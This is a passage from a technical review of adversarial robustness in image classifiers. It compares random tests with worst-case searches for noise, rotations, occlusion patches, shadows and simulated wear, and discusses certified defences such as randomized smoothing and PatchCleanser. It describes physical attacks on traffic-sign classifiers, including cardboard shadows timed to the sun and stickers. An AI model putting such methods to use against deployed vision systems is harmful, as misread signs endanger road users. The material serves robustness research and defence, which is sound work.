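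They attribute this to thresholding. The network appears to have learned to round values near black to black and values near white to white, which removes changes of up to 0.3. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 moves about one value in six by more than 0.3 in the harmful direction, and rounding can turn those values into errors, so a half-space is a poor model of this boundary.

Comparisons between networks can mislead on CIFAR-10 too. Training on noisy pictures increased noise tolerance more than adversarial training did, but adversarial training increased the distance to the nearest error more. The prediction is therefore safest when comparing networks with similar training, and a gradient attack on a sample of pictures can check whether it holds.

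### Randomized smoothing

Noise can also be used to guarantee robustness, but only for a smoothed classifier g built from the original classifier f, not for f itself. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to build g from any f. To label a picture, g adds Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common label.

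Suppose f gives the correct label to a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. Then no change with an ℓ2 size below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter g's label. (If the share of the runner-up class is known to be at most q, the radius is σ/2 · [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)], which may be larger.) The proof looks for the worst possible f:

1. An attacker shifts the picture by δ, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ as well.
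2. Of all classifiers that are right on a share p of the original cloud, the one that does worst on the shifted cloud has a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
3. That classifier is right on a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) of the shifted cloud.
4. This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so the correct label keeps its majority.

Since p = 1 − μ, R equals −σΦ⁻¹(μ), which is again the half-space distance. At σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.23, which is an estimate of the distance to the nearest error for f and a radius within which g has no errors. If f is linear, the two classifiers are identical and the nearest error lies exactly at the edge of the guaranteed region. If f is a neural network, it may have an error much closer to the picture. g can still be correct there, because a small region of errors hardly affects a majority vote.

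The guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to a network tested with noise but used without it. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified defences, likewise describes the method as turning the model into a smoothed classifier and certifying the smoothed classifier.

The sampling limit applies here too, because nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture to find a lower bound on p, with at most a 0.1% chance that the resulting radius was too large. This took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for an ImageNet one. Even if f labels all 100,000 copies correctly, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

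They trained the base networks on noisy pictures, since an ordinary network does poorly on them. Their ImageNet results from 2019 show how much accuracy the guarantee cost:

| ℓ2 radius | Correct and certified at that radius | Correct on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The first row used noise with σ = 0.25 and a typical ℓ2 size of about 97, nearly 200 times the certified radius of 0.5. A change of size 0.5 spread evenly over an ImageNet picture shifts each pixel value by only a third of a step on the 0-to-255 scale.

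The smoothed classifier also has to run the network many times for each picture, once on each noisy copy. With 100 copies, it declined to answer for 12% of ImageNet pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it declined for 1%. An attacker may be able to force such refusals by making the vote almost even, using changes slightly smaller than the certified radius.

More recent methods are designed to reduce the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times as fast. It also reports 84.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes whose absolute values add up to at most 0.5, compared with 69.8% for the best older method in the paper. The new method relies on treating the network as linear around each picture. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues assumes nothing about the network, so the two kinds of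 certificate may not be equally strong.

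## Rotation and translation, drawn at random and searched in full

Random noise is a weak test because a picture has thousands of pixel values, and a random change rarely moves enough of them in a harmful direction. A rotation combined with a shift involves only three numbers, the angle and the horizontal and vertical distances. A few random draws can therefore cover a good part of the possible combinations, and a tester can search nearly all of them.

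### Four tests on the same set of changes

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, compared four ways of choosing the three numbers (a revised version appeared in 2019). They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, followed by shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's size. That is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels on ImageNet pictures of 299 × 299. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

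u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δᵤ

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δᵥ

where θ is the angle and δᵤ and δᵥ are the shifts. The new positions usually fall between pixels, so the program blends neighbouring values. It fills any empty space at the edges with black.

The four tests differ only in how they pick θ, δᵤ and δᵥ:

- Random: one draw from the permitted ranges.
- Worst of 10: ten independent draws, of which the one that the network handles worst counts.
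- Gradient: a random starting point, then 200 steps up the slope of the loss, each 1% of a parameter's range.
- Grid: every combination of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, 775 in all.

Only the gradient attack uses the model's weights. The worst-of-10 and grid tests are black-box attacks, and a single random draw is model-agnostic. The table shows the accuracy of networks trained in the ordinary way.

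| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random draw | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient attack | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 draws | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 settings | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

With one random rotation and translation per picture, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy is mediocre, but a full grid search finds a combination that makes the network misclassify almost every picture. Trying ten random combinations per picture produces about four fifths of the drop from clean accuracy to grid-search accuracy on CIFAR-10, and almost two thirds on ImageNet.

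Rotations lowered accuracy more than shifts did, and the two together lowered it more than either alone. On CIFAR-10, the network kept 66.2% accuracy when the grid contained only shifts, 24.7% when it contained only rotations, and 2.8% when it contained both. About 22% of the pictures therefore survived every rotation but failed once the grid also included shifts. Testing rotations alone misses all of these failures, and testing shifts separately catches only those that a shift can cause by itself.

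A rotated picture loses its corners, which could explain some of the mistakes. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested networks on pictures with a wide black border, so that no part of the picture left the frame. Grid accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, where it was lower than without the border. The black filling isn't the main cause either, since the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was only 5.4% when a mirror image of the picture filled the empty space.

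The exact figures vary between networks. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) reports 9.5% for its own ordinary CIFAR-10 network on the same kind of grid. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) reports 0% on MNIST, whereas Engstrom and colleagues found 26.0% with a different architecture.

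Even a full grid search gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a harmful setting may lie between two grid points. When Yang and colleagues used a finer grid of 7,500 settings, the accuracy of three robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks fell by a further 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points, so 775 settings are nearly enough for images of that size. On ImageNet, neighbouring shifts in the coarser grid are 12 pixels apart, so the gap between the measured 31.4% and the true worst-case accuracy could be larger.

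### Why ten guesses beat 200 gradient steps

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gradient attack lowered accuracy about as much as one randomly chosen rotation and translation, even though gradient attacks are the standard tool for pixel changes and the attacker had the exact gradient of the loss for all three parameters (the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts).

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for several pictures against angle and shift, and found many local peaks, most of them low. Suppose a network mislabels a picture only when it is turned by 20 to 24 degrees, and the loss also has a small peak at 6 degrees. An attack that starts at 2 degrees climbs to 6 and stops there, where the label is still correct. The grid search tests 20, 22 and 24 degrees regardless of the loss at smaller angles. On MNIST there were fewer peaks, but large parts of the surface were flat, so the attack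 had no slope to follow.

Pixel attacks also face many local peaks in the loss, but those that Mądry and colleagues found with PGD were almost equally high, so it hardly mattered which one an attack reached. It matters a great deal when an attack can vary only the three parameters of rotation and translation. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the peaks are such an obstacle here because an attack in so few dimensions has few directions in which to get around them.

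The comparison is slightly unfair to the gradient attack, which had one starting point while worst-of-10 had ten. With ten starts, the gradient attack would be at least as strong as worst-of-10, provided the attacker also checked the label at each starting point. But much of its success would then come from the random draws rather than the gradient steps.

Other local searches have the same problem. Barbany Mayor tested an evolution strategy, which tries random settings near the most damaging one found so far and moves to any that does more damage. The network's accuracy on MNIST was 37.6% after 10 tries and 37.9% after 100, compared with 27.2% after ten independent random draws. Barbany Mayor suggests that the search seldom reaches the extreme settings where most failures occur because it starts from the unaltered picture. Spreading the tries across this small set of settings worked better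 than using feedback, although feedback made Square Attack far stronger than random noise.

White-box access therefore doesn't make a test strong by itself. An attacker with the weights can also run the grid search, so it would be a mistake to run only the gradient attack and report its 62.7% as the network's robustness to rotation and translation.

A full search is possible only because rotation and translation have so few parameters. Adding shearing and separate horizontal and vertical scaling, with five values for each, would increase the grid from 775 settings to 96,875. Barbany Mayor used random draws for this larger set, and they were enough against an ordinary MNIST network, whose accuracy was 0.2% under the worst of 10 draws and 0% under the worst of 100. For a more robust network, the same 100 draws could miss many of the errors a full search would find.

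### Failures cluster in some pictures

On CIFAR-10, 20.1% of pictures are classified correctly after all ten random rotations and translations. If every picture had the same 60.9% chance of being classified correctly after each one, only 0.609¹⁰, or 0.7%, would be correct after all ten. On ImageNet, the measured figure is 47.8%, while the same calculation gives 1.0%.

The calculation fails because some pictures are much more fragile than others. Suppose half the pictures are classified correctly at 91% of all settings and the other half at only 31%. One random draw then leaves an average of 61% correct. After ten draws, almost none of the fragile half have been classified correctly every time, but 0.91¹⁰, or 39%, of the other half have, which is 19% of all the pictures. Two groups are enough to nearly match both measured figures. After 775 draws, almost none of either half would be left,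 which also fits the 2.8% on the grid.

Engstrom and colleagues counted the grid settings at which the network misclassified each picture. Most pictures were misclassified at only a few settings, but a sizeable minority were misclassified at a fifth or more. On MNIST, this minority was about 10% of the digits the network had classified correctly.

Random accuracy therefore poorly predicts the result of a longer search. The first few draws find the pictures that fail under many rotations and translations, and later draws make slower progress because the remaining pictures fail under only a few. On ImageNet, 16% of the pictures are classified correctly in all 10 random draws but misclassified in the grid search.

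The angles at which a network mislabels a single ImageNet picture also tend to be scattered. The network may mislabel the picture at one angle, label it correctly a few degrees further on, and then mislabel it again. A test at only the two extremes, −30 and 30 degrees, can miss all of these errors.

### What training on rotated pictures changes

The usual remedy is augmentation, rotating and shifting each training picture at random. It raises the random score more reliably than the worst-case score. Engstrom and colleagues compared it with worst-of-10 training, which draws ten random combinations of rotation and shift for each picture and trains on the one with the highest loss. "Random" in the table means one random draw.

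| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 random | CIFAR-10 grid | ImageNet clean | ImageNet random | ImageNet grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Augmentation | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Worst of 10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

On ImageNet, augmentation raised accuracy on randomly drawn rotations and translations by 5.2 percentage points, but raised accuracy under a full grid search by only 1.5. It also lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 10 points. When the grid contained only translations, accuracy under the full search fell from 60.4% to 45.7%. Testing only random draws would therefore suggest that the network had become more robust, and would miss this drop.

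Augmentation raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 2.8% to 58.9%. Random accuracy rose to 90.9%, slightly above clean accuracy, which on its own would suggest that rotation was no longer a problem. But the random test draws its settings from the same ranges as the augmentation, so it measures accuracy on the kind of picture the network was trained on.

Random draws also hide most of the advantage of worst-of-10 training over augmentation. On CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 training scores 1.4 points higher on the random test and 10.3 points higher on the grid. On ImageNet, the differences are 4.6 and 19.9 points. Worst-of-10 training takes about six times as long as ordinary training, but it doesn't reduce clean accuracy on ImageNet.

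Random changes can also serve as a defence at test time. Engstrom and colleagues had the network classify several slightly rotated and shifted copies of each picture and return the most common label. This raised grid accuracy from 52.8% to 56.5% for an ImageNet network trained with the worst-of-10 method, but lowered it from 26.0% to 18.8% for the ordinary MNIST network.

Yang and colleagues improved on worst-of-10 training by adding a penalty whenever the network's output for a transformed picture differed from its output for the original. This raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.2% to 77.5%. Their best network, trained with transformed pictures found in five gradient steps, reached 78.9%. The gradient method was still a poor test, because three CIFAR-10 networks trained with it kept 88% to 90% accuracy under attack by the same method but only 64% to 78% on the grid.

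They also proved that robustness to such transformations need not reduce clean accuracy if all the transformed versions of a picture have the same label and training data is unlimited. This fits the result on SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street, where worst-of-10 training raised clean accuracy from 95.5% to 96.0% and grid accuracy from 18.9% to 90.4%. On CIFAR-10, where training data is limited and pictures are mostly upright, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by a point or two.

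Special architectures did not remove the need for this training. Yang and colleagues tested a network designed to handle turns of 90 degrees, and its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 grid was only 16.9%. Training it on random rotations raised that to 71.6%. Engstrom and colleagues also found that training networks against ℓ∞ attacks, which make small changes to pixels, did not make them robust to rotation and translation.

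### Newer models

Most of these networks are convolutional and date from 2019 or earlier. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and process them as a sequence, so shifting the picture by a few pixels changes what each patch contains.

Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tested ImageNet transformers on all 169 combinations of horizontal and vertical shifts of up to 6 pixels, less than 3% of the picture's width. Pixels that left one side of the picture reappeared on the other. XCiT-Small gave the same label after a random shift for 91.4% of pictures, but its accuracy fell from 82.0% on unshifted pictures to 70.9% under the worst shift. The accuracy of the smaller XCiT-Nano fell from 70.4% to 50.9%.

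A change of architecture can nearly close the gap for shifts. Michaeli and Soudry redesigned the network so that shifting the input hardly affects its final output. The small version had 81.8% accuracy on clean images and 81.3% under the worst shift, but training took 487 hours instead of 69. An older design had 81.3% accuracy in both cases, because it is built to give identical answers for all whole-pixel shifts. Its accuracy under the worst shift fell to 78.2% when the grid included half-pixel shifts.

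Vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture, are unstable under the same changes. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels and rotated them by 30 degrees in each direction. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, ran similar tests on a small open model, Qwen3-VL-2B. Both teams counted how often a single change altered the answer, and how many pictures had at least one altered answer.

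| Model | Change | Single changes that altered the answer | Pictures affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Shift | 8% | 19% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Rotation | 8% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Shift | 7% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Rotation | 8% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Shift | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Rotation | 12.2% | 16.6% |

Failures cluster on certain pictures here too. If each of the eight shifts had independently altered 8% of GPT-4o's answers, about half the pictures would have been affected, but only 19% were. The rotation figures probably understate the worst case, because Rosenfeld and colleagues tried only two angles. On the other hand, rotation can change the correct answer to some questions, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up.

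Newer and larger models are not necessarily more stable. Wani and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but at least as sensitive to the changes. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) reports that vision-language models handle some orientations but fail badly at others. In *What DINO saw* (2026), rotating images by 90 degrees cut a vision transformer's score for labelling image regions from 0.762 to 0.456, though this was one fixed rotation and the task was not classification. None of these studies searched rotations and shifts together, so they don't show how far a current model's accuracy would fall on a grid like the one from 2017.

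In Wani and colleagues' test, shifts turned 694 correct answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into correct ones. Average accuracy hardly changes, because the gains offset most of the losses. Worst-case accuracy includes all 694 losses and none of the gains, because an image the model gets wrong without a shift already counts as a failure.

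## Occlusion and shadow, placed at random and placed by search

A blank rectangle of fixed size can vary only in its horizontal and vertical position. That is even fewer settings than a rotation combined with a shift, so a tester can try nearly every position. If an attacker can also choose what the rectangle contains, the number of possible changes becomes enormous. The word "occlusion" covers both cases, so a score for "robustness to occlusion" means little unless the tester states what the attacker could vary.

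### Choosing the place and the contents

Tests with a covered region come in three kinds:

- Random blank: the tester covers a region with a plain colour at a random place, which is a model-agnostic change.
- Worst-placed blank: the attacker controls only the position and can find the worst one with a black-box attack.
- Adversarial patch: the attacker also controls every pixel value inside the region. Attackers usually set these values with a white-box attack.

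A 7 × 7 square fits into a 32 × 32 picture in 26 × 26 = 676 places, so a tester can try them all. But the 147 pixel values inside the square have 256^147 possible combinations, a number with 355 digits.

Random placement can be a good way to find a position that causes an error. Suppose a network mislabels a 224 × 224 picture of a bird only when a 50 × 50 square hides the whole head, which is 20 × 20 pixels. The square hides the head in 31 × 31 = 961 of its 30,625 possible positions, or about 3%. One randomly placed square will probably not cover all of it, but if 100 are tried, there is a 96% chance that at least one will.

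Filling the square with random values is a far weaker attack than choosing them. If the 147 values under the square are all mid-grey, or 0.5, in the linear classifier with weights of +0.01 and −0.01, a mid-grey square leaves the score unchanged. An attacker who sets each value to 0 or 1, whichever lowers the score, reduces it by 147 × 0.005 = 0.735, enough to make the cat picture's score of 0.5 negative. Random black and white values typically shift the score by only 0.06. The chosen values shift it √147, or about 12, times as much, for the same reason that random noise is √d times weaker than a chosen change.

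### Rectangles filled by gradient

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, combined the two searches. They wanted a simple model of attacks such as stickers on a road sign or patterned glasses frames, which change a small part of the scene by a large amount. Their rectangular occlusion attack has three steps:

1. Place a grey rectangle at each position on a grid and record the loss.
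2. Keep the position with the highest loss.
3. Run PGD on the pixel values inside the rectangle, with an ℓ∞ limit of half the full range.

The worst position for a grey rectangle may not be the worst position for one filled in by PGD, so the attack can miss harmful patches. Running PGD at every position would be more thorough but much slower.

Wu and colleagues don't report accuracy with the grey rectangle alone, so their results can't show how much the third step adds. *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (2022) also gives only the result of the whole attack, which lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93.12% to 32.93%.

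A separate experiment by Wu and colleagues gives some indication of whether covering part of a picture alone explains such losses. They optimised a single patch on 27 photographs of faces, to work on other faces too, and placed it at random positions. The networks had to tell ten people apart. The table compares an ordinary network with one trained on ℓ∞ attacks and one trained on the rectangular occlusion attack.

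| Share of picture covered | Ordinary | Trained on ℓ∞ attacks | Trained on rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.30% | 94.15% | 99.30% |
| 5% | 80.69% | 48.26% | 98.72% |
| 10% | 41.21% | 34.38% | 97.83% |
| 15% | 19.41% | 28.85% | 97.18% |
| 20% | 9.76% | 23.54% | 81.24% |
| 25% | 5.75% | 19.02% | 24.19% |

With 10% of the picture covered, the network trained on rectangles still recognised 97.83% of the faces. The uncovered part therefore contained enough information, so lost information does not explain the ordinary network's drop to 41.21%. The cause could be the patch's contents or a sensitivity to any foreign object in the picture. Testing a blank patch at the same positions would have distinguished between these explanations.

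Training on ℓ∞ attacks made the network worse against small patches. The networks trained on rectangles in turn failed against ℓ∞ attacks, with 0% accuracy on faces under PGD at 8/255. Robustness to one of these perturbation sets is therefore weak evidence of robustness to the other.

Wu and colleagues optimised the contents of stickers at fixed places on 40 stop signs from LISA. After 1,000 optimisation steps, the ordinary network recognised 25% of the signs, and the network trained on images partly covered by rectangles recognised 90.5%. That training lowered accuracy on unaltered signs of all kinds from 98.69% to 92.51%. The stickers existed only in digital images, so the experiment didn't test the effects of printing, distance or viewing angle.

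### How blank masks can rule out a patch

A network that tolerates blank rectangles can still fail against a patch, as the linear classifier does. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) turns tolerance of blank masks into a guarantee against patches by running the network on many masked copies of each picture.

The defender first assumes a maximum patch size, such as 39 × 39 pixels, or 3% of a 224 × 224 picture. The masks are 69 × 69 and start 31 pixels apart, with six positions in each direction and 36 in total. A patch that sticks out past the right edge of one mask must start at least 31 pixels to the right of that mask's left edge, which is where the next mask begins. At least one mask therefore always hides the whole patch. The defence, called double masking, then works as follows:

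1. Classify the picture under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority, leave it in place, and add each of the 36 masks in turn. If all the resulting labels match the one obtained with the single mask, return that label.
3. If no minority label passes this check, return the majority label.

Suppose the network labels the unattacked picture correctly under every pair of masks, including the same mask twice. Then no single patch of the assumed size can make the procedure return a wrong label, whatever its contents and position:

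- Under the mask that hides the patch, the attacked picture is identical to the unattacked picture with that mask, so its label is correct. The 36 labels can't all agree on a wrong one.
- A wrong minority label can't pass step 2, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label.
- If the majority label is wrong, the mask that hides the patch has a correct minority label. Adding any second mask leaves an unattacked picture under two masks, so all the labels are correct and the minority label passes.

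The condition doesn't involve the patch, so a tester can check it without designing an attack, by running the network on all 666 different pairs of blank masks. The result covers every possible content of a 39 × 39 patch.

With a vision transformer on ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues certified 59.0% of pictures against patches covering 3% of the image and 62.1% against patches covering 2%. The best earlier defence in their comparison certified 26.0% against the 2% patches. Clean accuracy was about 84%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network. The certified percentages are lower bounds on worst-case accuracy, because the network may still classify a picture that fails the mask test correctly under every patch.

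As with randomized smoothing, the guarantee covers the whole procedure, not the network alone. The defender also has to guess the attacker's limits correctly. On 500 test pictures, certified accuracy was 68.2% against a square patch covering 1% of the picture, 49.8% against any rectangle of that area, and 45.8% against two such squares. Using 36 masks makes classification slow, at 672 milliseconds per picture. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3% of pictures against patches covering 2% of the picture.

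### Training on random and worst-case masks

For pairs of blank masks, the mask test gives the exact worst-case accuracy. But two 69 × 69 masks can hide 19% of a picture, and some pairs hide the object completely. No classifier can be expected to identify a completely hidden object, so some of the measured errors are due to the test rather than the network.

Xiang and colleagues trained their networks on pictures with two randomly placed masks. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), Saha, Yu and colleagues trained on the most harmful masks instead. Their greedy search tries each mask alone, keeps the one with the highest loss, and then tries each of the others alongside it. With a set of nine 100 × 100 masks, this takes 17 runs of the network per picture, while trying every pair would take 45.

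The table shows the share of pictures certified for a ResNet, with patches of 3% on ImageNet and 2.4% on the other two collections. The second row gives the results for masks placed over the region that most influenced the network's label according to Grad-CAM, which uses the network's gradients.

| Masks during training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.2% | 72.0% | 43.2% |
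| Over the most influential region | 47.0% | 74.4% | 40.1% |
| Greedy search | 51.6% | 79.4% | 53.4% |
| Search of all pairs | 51.6% | 79.7% | 52.8% |

All four methods draw on the same nine masks, so the gains come from choosing harmful ones. Greedy search did about as well as the full search. Covering the most influential region helped much less, and on SVHN it was worse than random placement. Saha and colleagues suggest that a mask hides part of the image and also adds long straight edges, whose position can affect the network's prediction.

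The benefit was similar for a vision transformer with 36 masks. Training on harmful masks instead of the random masks of Xiang and colleagues raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 58.1% to 62.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.1% to 82.0%.

This comparison concerns masks used in training, but Saha and colleagues don't report accuracy on test pictures with randomly placed masks, so the gap between average-case and worst-case accuracy can't be calculated from their results. For the transformer trained on random masks, average-case accuracy is probably between 58.1%, its accuracy with the worst pair of masks, and 83.1%, its accuracy on clean pictures.

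### Shadows on traffic signs

A shadow darkens a sign without hiding it, so people can still read it easily. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) searched for shadows that make a classifier misread the sign. They converted each picture to a format that stores lightness separately from colour, then multiplied the lightness inside a triangle by 0.43. This was the average ratio of lightness in shaded areas to lightness in unshaded areas in 400 photographs of real shadows, where the colour values changed much less.

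The attacker controls only the triangle's three corners, or six numbers. To choose them, Zhong and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation, a search method modelled on flocks of birds looking for food:

1. Start with a group of candidate triangles and query the target with each one.
2. Record the target's confidence in the correct label, where lower is better for the attacker.
3. Move each triangle towards the best version of itself so far and the best triangle that the whole group has found.
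4. Repeat until the label is wrong or the attempt runs out of steps, and restart up to four times if it fails.

They also tried estimating the gradient from scores, but the estimates were unstable. They think this is because corner positions are whole numbers and each pixel is either inside the triangle or outside it.

The table shows the results for two small convolutional networks, one for each collection of signs. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

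| Lightness left in the shadow | LISA success | LISA queries | GTSRB success | GTSRB queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 27 | 97.37% | 98 |
| 43% | 98.23% | 91 | 90.47% | 127 |
| 70% | 72.71% | 293 | 66.73% | 343 |

Even a faint shadow that left 70% of the lightness fooled the networks on at least about two thirds of the signs. Zhong and colleagues had excluded signs that were already dark or in shadow, so the rates apply to well-lit signs.

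The reported shadow results include no accuracy for randomly placed shadows, so they don't show how much of the success comes from the search. The query counts are consistent with harmful shadows being fairly common. If 1% of random triangles fooled the network on each sign, independent guesses would need 100 queries on average, close to the measured 91 and 127. But a test with one random shadow per sign would then show 99% accuracy, while a search would fool the network on nearly every sign.

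Zhong and colleagues ran physical tests in five set-ups. Outdoors, they used a piece of cardboard to cast the chosen shadow on a speed limit 25 sign and filmed it while moving closer. The network misread all 220 frames, 95.91% of them as speed limit 35. Indoors, they lit four signs with a flashlight in a dark stairwell, and the network misread 95% to 100% of the 100 frames for each sign. To find shadows that would still work in these conditions, they averaged the target's scores over copies of the picture with random changes in brightness, perspective, blur and shadow strength.

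These tests show that the attack can work outside a computer, but five signs are too few to estimate how often it would work. Frames from one video are nearly identical, so the 220 frames amount to far fewer than 220 independent trials. For the outdoor test, the researchers marked the sign's outline in each frame by hand, which a car would have to do automatically.

One simulation used eight German speed limit signs and a fixed piece of cardboard whose shadow moved with the sun. The classifier mislabeled the signs for between dozens of seconds and several minutes around the planned time of 8:30 in the morning. It mislabeled one speed limit 30 sign for 2 minutes and 45 seconds, and labeled it correctly before and after. An attacker could use the sun's movement to time a failure, but a small movement of a harmful shadow can also make it harmless.

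As a defence, Zhong and colleagues retrained the networks with a random shadow on every training picture, because searching for the worst shadow each time would have taken too long. The share of signs on which the attack failed rose from 1.7% to 40.9% on LISA and from 9.5% to 25.6% on GTSRB, while accuracy on unaltered signs fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. Successful attacks on the retrained networks needed about 850 queries on LISA and 465 on GTSRB.

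Training on random shadows improved robustness with almost no loss of accuracy, but the search still found a harmful shadow for about three in five LISA signs and three in four GTSRB signs. Training on random rotations had a similar weakness on ImageNet. Training on the worst of several random shadows, as Engstrom and colleagues did for rotations, would take less computation than a full search at every step.

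### Damage that looks natural

Rust, scratches and faded paint stay on a sign until someone repairs or replaces it, whereas a shadow moves with the sun. Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore searched for damage that fools a classifier in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*. They trained an image generator on pictures of clean and damaged signs to represent each kind of damage as a list of numbers, called a style code. The attack adjusts this code to lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and the generator draws the sign with the corresponding damage.

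Irshad and colleagues report that the attack misleads networks on two traffic-sign datasets, in digital images and in physical tests. They also report that training on the generated images improves recognition of signs with real damage.

The paper describes the perturbations as emerging passively over time, which is true of ordinary wear but not of damage chosen by a search to fool a classifier. The attack shows that realistic-looking damage can cause a mistake, and a vandal might imitate that damage. It doesn't measure how often weather alone would cause a mistake, which is a question of average-case accuracy. The generator could help measure this because it can also draw style codes at random, without using the classifier, but the random draws would have to resemble the damage on real roads. In either test, someone would have to check that the generated signs are still readable, because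 the generator's training favors preserving a sign's meaning but doesn't guarantee it.

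## What noise, occlusion and rotation tests do measure

The usual argument against random tests has three steps:

1. A random test estimates a classifier's average error rate over a perturbation set.
2. That average can be low even if almost every picture has a harmful perturbation close by.
3. Anyone who can choose the perturbation will choose a harmful one.

So a classifier that scores well on a random test may still be easy to attack. This conclusion follows if all three steps hold, but each step depends on conditions that are easy to overlook.

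A random test estimates an average, but small details of the test can change that average a lot. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network under the strongest Gaussian noise in a public benchmark. The network labelled 57% of the pictures correctly when they added the noise themselves, but only 10% when they used the benchmark's files, which are lightly compressed JPEGs. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

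### How much a low average can hide

Suppose a perturbation set contains N changes and the test draws each with equal probability. A picture with at least one harmful change then has an error rate of at least 1/N. So if the average error rate over all pictures is μ, the share of pictures with a harmful change is at most Nμ.

If the average error rate over the grid of 775 rotations and shifts is 0.01%, then at most 7.75% of pictures have a setting that causes an error. The same calculation gives no useful bound for the 17^3,072 pixel changes within 8/255 on CIFAR-10, because every picture could have a change that causes an error while the average error rate stays far too low to measure.

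The gap between random and grid accuracy can be small even when the bound allows a large one. Engstrom and colleagues trained an MNIST network on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts, drawn from slightly wider ranges than the test used. Its accuracy was 99.4% under one random draw and 97.9% under the full grid, a gap of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 68 points for the ordinary MNIST network.

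Average error rates under strong noise are often sizeable. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on pictures with added noise of σ = 0.15. Under that noise, it labelled 99.9% of its training pictures correctly, but only 77.5% of new ones.

### When one test is weaker than another

Test A is weaker than test B, in a strict sense, if every classifier that passes B also passes A. Suppose that passing means at least 90% accuracy. For a single perturbation set, a random test is then weaker than a complete search, because average-case accuracy is never below worst-case accuracy. (This ignores sampling error in the random test.)

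A network that passes an attack based on an incomplete search can still fail a random test. In the rotation experiment on CIFAR-10, the white-box gradient attack left the ordinary network with 62.7% accuracy, and one random draw left it with 60.9%. If the pass mark were 62%, the network would pass the gradient attack and fail the random test.

The guarantee also no longer holds when the two tests use different perturbation sets, unless the search covers everything the random test can draw. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves a CIFAR-10 image about three times as far in ℓ2 distance as the largest change allowed under an 8/255 limit. A classifier could therefore withstand every change within that limit and still mislabel nearly all the noisy copies.

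Rotation provides a measured example. Engstrom and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks:

| Network | Unaltered pictures | One random rotation and shift | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |

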